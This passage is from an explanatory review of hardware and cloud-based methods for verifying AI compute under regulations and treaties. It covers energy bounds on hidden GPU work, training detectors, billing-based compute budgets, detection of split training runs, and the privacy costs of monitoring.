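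The next reduction, to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator is hiding useful computation. The researchers measured the figure of 0.51 picojoules by multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. They therefore converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. The more efficient of two versions used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much, so the same unexplained energy would power only about a fifth as many operations.

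This assumption would help even without a rerun. Putting 2.53 picojoules into the formula with only the number format checked gives a bound of about 0.40. But the researchers do not claim that all useful work takes that much energy, and an operator would have a reason to look for work that takes less.

The last step removes the readings from a cold GPU with nothing loaded, since a GPU that is busy throughout the monitored period can't be in that state. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from the overhead. If the verifier had a trusted reading of the overhead, the bound would be 0.030.

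A bound of 0.059 would still let an operator hide about three weeks of a GPU's full capacity in a year. That might be acceptable under many agreements, but the bound depends on a clock reading that nobody can yet provide and on assumptions that an operator may violate. With today's tools, a verifier can only establish a bound of about one machine.

### Limits of the measurements

All the measurements come from one model of GPU in one computer cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but the numbers may not.

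The researchers also had no permission to change the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% during the main measurements, but a real operator could change it. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI computers used outside data centres, found that energy per operation was lowest at a medium clock speed. If the A100 behaves similarly, an operator could make both declared and hidden work use less energy than in the experiments, and 1.16 would be too low. It could not rise above 2, because the capacity limit would still apply.

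Kimpson and colleagues read energy from the GPU's own meter, although a verifier would use one outside the chip. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this energy counter, so they took their 5% figure from the power readings of much older GPUs. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the A100's built-in power sensor samples only 25% of the running time. Whether the energy counter has the same gaps is undocumented. Such gaps would matter less in Kimpson and colleagues' experiments than in everyday use, because the main measurements repeated the same calculation for about a second and a half. An outside meter would avoid the gaps but also include power lost in conversion and used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

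No version of the bound covers a whole data centre. Each GPU has its own capacity limit, and the operator can choose how to divide declared work among GPUs and number formats. Multiplying 1.16 by the number of GPUs would therefore go beyond what the study shows.

### Why training can still be easy to detect

The weak bound is consistent with the high detection rates that the same three researchers reported for training in a simulated data centre, because the two results are based on different information.

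The bound uses only the total energy over a period. If an operator can freely vary the energy per operation from moment to moment, a detailed power recording limits the possible amount of computation no more tightly than the total does. The training detector instead compares the strength of training's regular rhythm with other fluctuations at the same moment, so slow changes in the overall level don't affect it. Similarly, the classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used only features that don't depend on signal strength.

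A detection rate describes how a monitor performed on particular training runs and disguises, while the bound on hidden computation has to cover every use of the unexplained energy, including inference, scientific computing and multiplying zeros. An operator might therefore be able to hide a lot of computation from an energy check but not a training run from a detector.

A training alarm doesn't show how much of the GPU the training used, however. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor flagged every window in which training and inference ran together, whether the target share for training was 25%, 50% or 75%. Counting flagged windows would show only how long training lasted.

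This matters if an agreement allows small training runs and forbids large ones. Kimpson and colleagues note that their rhythm detector would also react to permitted training, and that determining a run's size would require knowing the total energy. The verifier would then have only the weak bound to rely on.

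## Would this monitoring serve the rules proposed for AI?

Existing rules measure the size of training runs in operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as still in force in September 2026. In the US, from October 2023 until a later order revoked it in January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

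Both rules relied on developers' own figures. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check those figures. In six interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies said they often already collect data on how customers use their chips, to help them run their services efficiently.

A regulator who wanted to use such readings would need answers to several questions, and hardware monitoring can help with only some of them.

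| What a rule may need to know | What hardware readings can show | What else a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this chip training a model? | Usually the answer, if the readings are genuine | Protection against operators who test disguises on a copy of the detector |
| How much computation did the run use? | A rough upper limit | Records of how many chips the run used, and for how long |
| Who ran it? | Nothing | Identity checks on customers |
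| Do runs at different sites belong together? | Data traffic between the sites | Records shared between cloud companies |
| What can the model do, and what data trained it? | Almost nothing | Access to the model or its training records |
| Does the operator have undeclared chips? | Nothing | Chip registries, inspections and intelligence |

### How much computation did a run use?

With today's tools, a power meter can't rule out hidden work of about a GPU's full capacity. A cloud company has a simpler measure, because it knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls the result a theoretical compute budget:

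C = N × P × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed the customer probably reached, and t is the rental time. Customers would find it hard to falsify these records because the company uses them for billing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* uses this method to estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, because NVIDIA's published peak for its fastest H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, gives about 38,000 chips.

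The budget is an upper limit on the computation used for training, since the customer may have used the chips for something else. A company that served chatbots from 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks without training anything. The budget therefore shows only which customers could have done a large training run, and a classifier would be needed to identify those who did.

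*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. It suggests that customers declare their large jobs, and that the cloud company check these declarations with a classifier and follow up on doubtful cases.

### Who ran it, and was it one run or several?

Cloud companies can check who their customers are, as banks do, including who ultimately owns the company renting the chips. Ansari rates these checks as near-term. They are straightforward for one cloud company but hard to coordinate between several, so a customer rejected by one may go to another.

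A developer could also split a run between accounts or companies to stay below a threshold. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model, could in theory have presented its training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect training runs that have been split up. Each cloud company would compare a job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of data links between servers. A job that exceeds all three would count as training, and one that exceeds one or two would count as potential training. The suggested threshold for total operations is 10²⁴, a hundredth of the former US limit, so that large pieces of a split run still exceed it.

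The next step is to add up each customer's suspicious jobs across all the cloud companies. The total includes jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or rate is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguises can't defeat the thresholds because a disguise only adds activity and can't reduce the operations or bandwidth that training needs. This is a good reason to expect few missed runs, but the method could produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set the rate threshold so low that training a leading model below it would take three to four years. A run of 10²⁶ operations over three years averages about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is roughly the output of 3,000 H100s at 34% of peak speed. Any customer with that many busy GPUs would face inspection, even if it only ran chatbots.

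Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect that only a few companies will be able to afford leading models. More customers will face these inspections as more companies run large inference services. A telemetry classifier could reduce that number, and Rahman and Tajdari offer theirs for this purpose in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on cloud records. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host such runs and that these companies share their records. The method also adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it would miss a developer who used several front companies unless the identity checks exposed them. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also proposes monitoring AI work below the reporting threshold. This might reveal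 split runs, as well as an adversary that rents chips for small jobs to free its own for training.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if training were split into parts that exchange almost no data. Early experiments with such training reduced communication about 500-fold, but they used only 32 GPUs and models of up to a billion weights. Ansari reports that startups have since trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, and that one project exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether this kind of training would work for the largest models.

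Developers also have legitimate reasons to spread a run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts, and projects 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Permits and power for a single site of that size are hard to get. Traffic between sites is therefore weak evidence of evasion, although it can help a regulator add up the computation used in a declared run.

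### Rules about the model itself

Some proposed rules concern what a model learned or what it can do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) lists things such rules might cover, including the training data, the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and the model's scores on agreed tests. Readings of power, temperature or utilisation show almost nothing about these.

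Shavit's design therefore has each chip's firmware occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random and match the saved weights to a training record. They and the developer then repeat parts of the training on a computer both sides trust, to check that the record is genuine.

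Checking a fairly small sample of chips can be enough. If a forbidden run used 1% of an operator's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the chips need secure firmware, which many of those sold by 2023 lacked. Ansari also says that methods for proving how a model was trained still need research.

A rule could also limit a model's ability directly, for example by capping how well it predicts text. Hardware readings would be little help in enforcing such a rule, because two training runs can draw the same power and produce models that differ greatly in how well they predict text. A verifier would have to test the model on agreed text. Hardware monitoring could still help show that the developer had not secretly trained a better model.

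### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hardware monitoring as part of a larger system. A verifier has to establish that the operator described its declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. An operator that wants to cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks. If the verifier had a 99% chance of detecting undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the operator would use the hidden one.

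They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Trusted logs of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems, and older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | A comparison of the data exchanged with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
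| Sensors outside the chips | A check that declared work accounts for all the computation | New sensors, and trusted computers to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of violations from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator did not volunteer | Hard for third parties to check |

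The outside-sensor layer combines rerunning samples of the declared work with measuring the total to see whether anything is left over. Kimpson and colleagues' A100 results suggest that the second method is still weak if the sensor is a power meter. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around all three technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start much sooner.

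Their proposal covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They doubt that outside sensors could verify anything much smaller, because a small deployment could go undetected within the margin of error.

### What is ready to use?

Ansari finds that the most mature methods suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. Billing records, workload classification in cooperative clouds and physical inspections are ready to use. A treaty between rivals would depend more on meters inside chips and proof of training, and both still need research.

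Ansari's evidence for workload classification is weaker than the review's rating suggests. The review cites 95% accuracy at identifying AI training in MIT's recordings, but the labelled recordings contained no inference. A later study by Rahman and Tajdari supports the rating better. It also includes the tests against deliberate evasion that Ansari had found missing, but only on computers with up to eight GPUs.

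### Does the line between training and inference still matter?

Monitoring that separates training from inference is useful only if the distinction matters to the rule. Ansari's *Beyond Training* argues that the distinction matters less than it did, because models now gain much of their ability after the main training run. A model can give better answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Software that provides tools and memory can turn a modest model into a capable agent. Developers can also compress a strong model until it runs on a home computer.

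*Beyond Training* gives the hypothetical example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations. A developer might reach it with 10²⁴ by using more computation for each answer. The model would then be well below both the EU threshold and the former US one.

Some training is also too small for the thresholds to catch. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. A classifier might detect fine-tuning, but it couldn't distinguish making a model more dangerous from teaching it to answer customers' questions.

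In reinforcement learning, some GPUs may generate answers while others train the model on them, so a rule that counted only the GPUs flagged as training could leave out those generating the answers.

More efficient training methods weaken fixed thresholds too. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, which is below the EU threshold. Regulators can lower a threshold, but it would then cover many more harmless models.

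One defence of thresholds is that they are only a first screen. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects new abilities and their risks to appear first in models that take a lot of computation. A threshold can direct attention to those models even if it reveals little about how dangerous each one is. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for this, but not sufficient.

Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computation can permanently prevent AI from gaining a particular ability. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build something similar cheaply. Verification would still be valuable if the limit eventually stopped working, provided that governments used the time to make these preparations.

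Another reply is to regulate large-scale inference as well. Running many copies of a model also takes many chips, so the amount of computation is still some indication of the scale of the risk. Baker and colleagues' framework covers deployment for this reason. A monitor like Kimpson's, which flags anything the operator has not declared, would not need to distinguish training from inference, though it suits only predictable work.

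*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to govern inference and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial service. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to agreements that restrict large training runs but not inference, which also most need a training detector. Rules covering all large-scale computing would avoid much of the problem, but verifiers would have to examine far more legitimate work.

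### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Supporters argue that monitoring could replace blunter restrictions. If the US could verify how a buyer used the chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues make this argument but doubt that governments would relax existing controls without extremely high confidence in the monitoring. They think monitoring is more likely to prevent new restrictions than to loosen existing ones. They also argue that companies and governments would feel less pressure to neglect safety if they could see that their rivals were following the same rules.

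They add that the rules could be narrow, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The critics Ansari cites doubt that the rules will stay so narrow. Mueller argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling computing in general, which is unrealistic at best. Hooker objects that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds.

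The expense and slowdown from monitoring depend mainly on whom the verifier has to trust. A cloud company already has billing records, and coarse telemetry barely slows its customers' work. A treaty between rivals might require sensors in every server, trusted computers for rerunning work and the replacement of older chips. Even the confidential mode on current NVIDIA GPUs slows training noticeably.

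Protecting secrets is also a problem, since even coarse readings can reveal details of a model's design. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on computers that both sides have inspected and that release little more than a verdict.

Opponents also worry about who would control the system. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries, and that countries that import their chips would resent giving the US and its allies more power over them. The worry is greatest for chips that a foreign authority could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This is less of a problem with monitors that only take readings, though a government could still use them to watch companies it disliked.

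Extending the rules to inference would bring monitoring closer to ordinary users. A training run involves one developer, while an inference service handles requests from millions of people, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests affects their privacy much more directly. Measuring only a data centre's total computation would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't show what people used the model for.

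Shavit's proposal and that of Baker and colleagues both cover only large-scale computing, partly to protect ordinary users. They leave out many of the fine-tuned and compressed models that give rise to the main objection to thresholds. To cover those models, governments would have to monitor small clusters and personal computers, but Shavit considers policing people's own computers ethically unacceptable.
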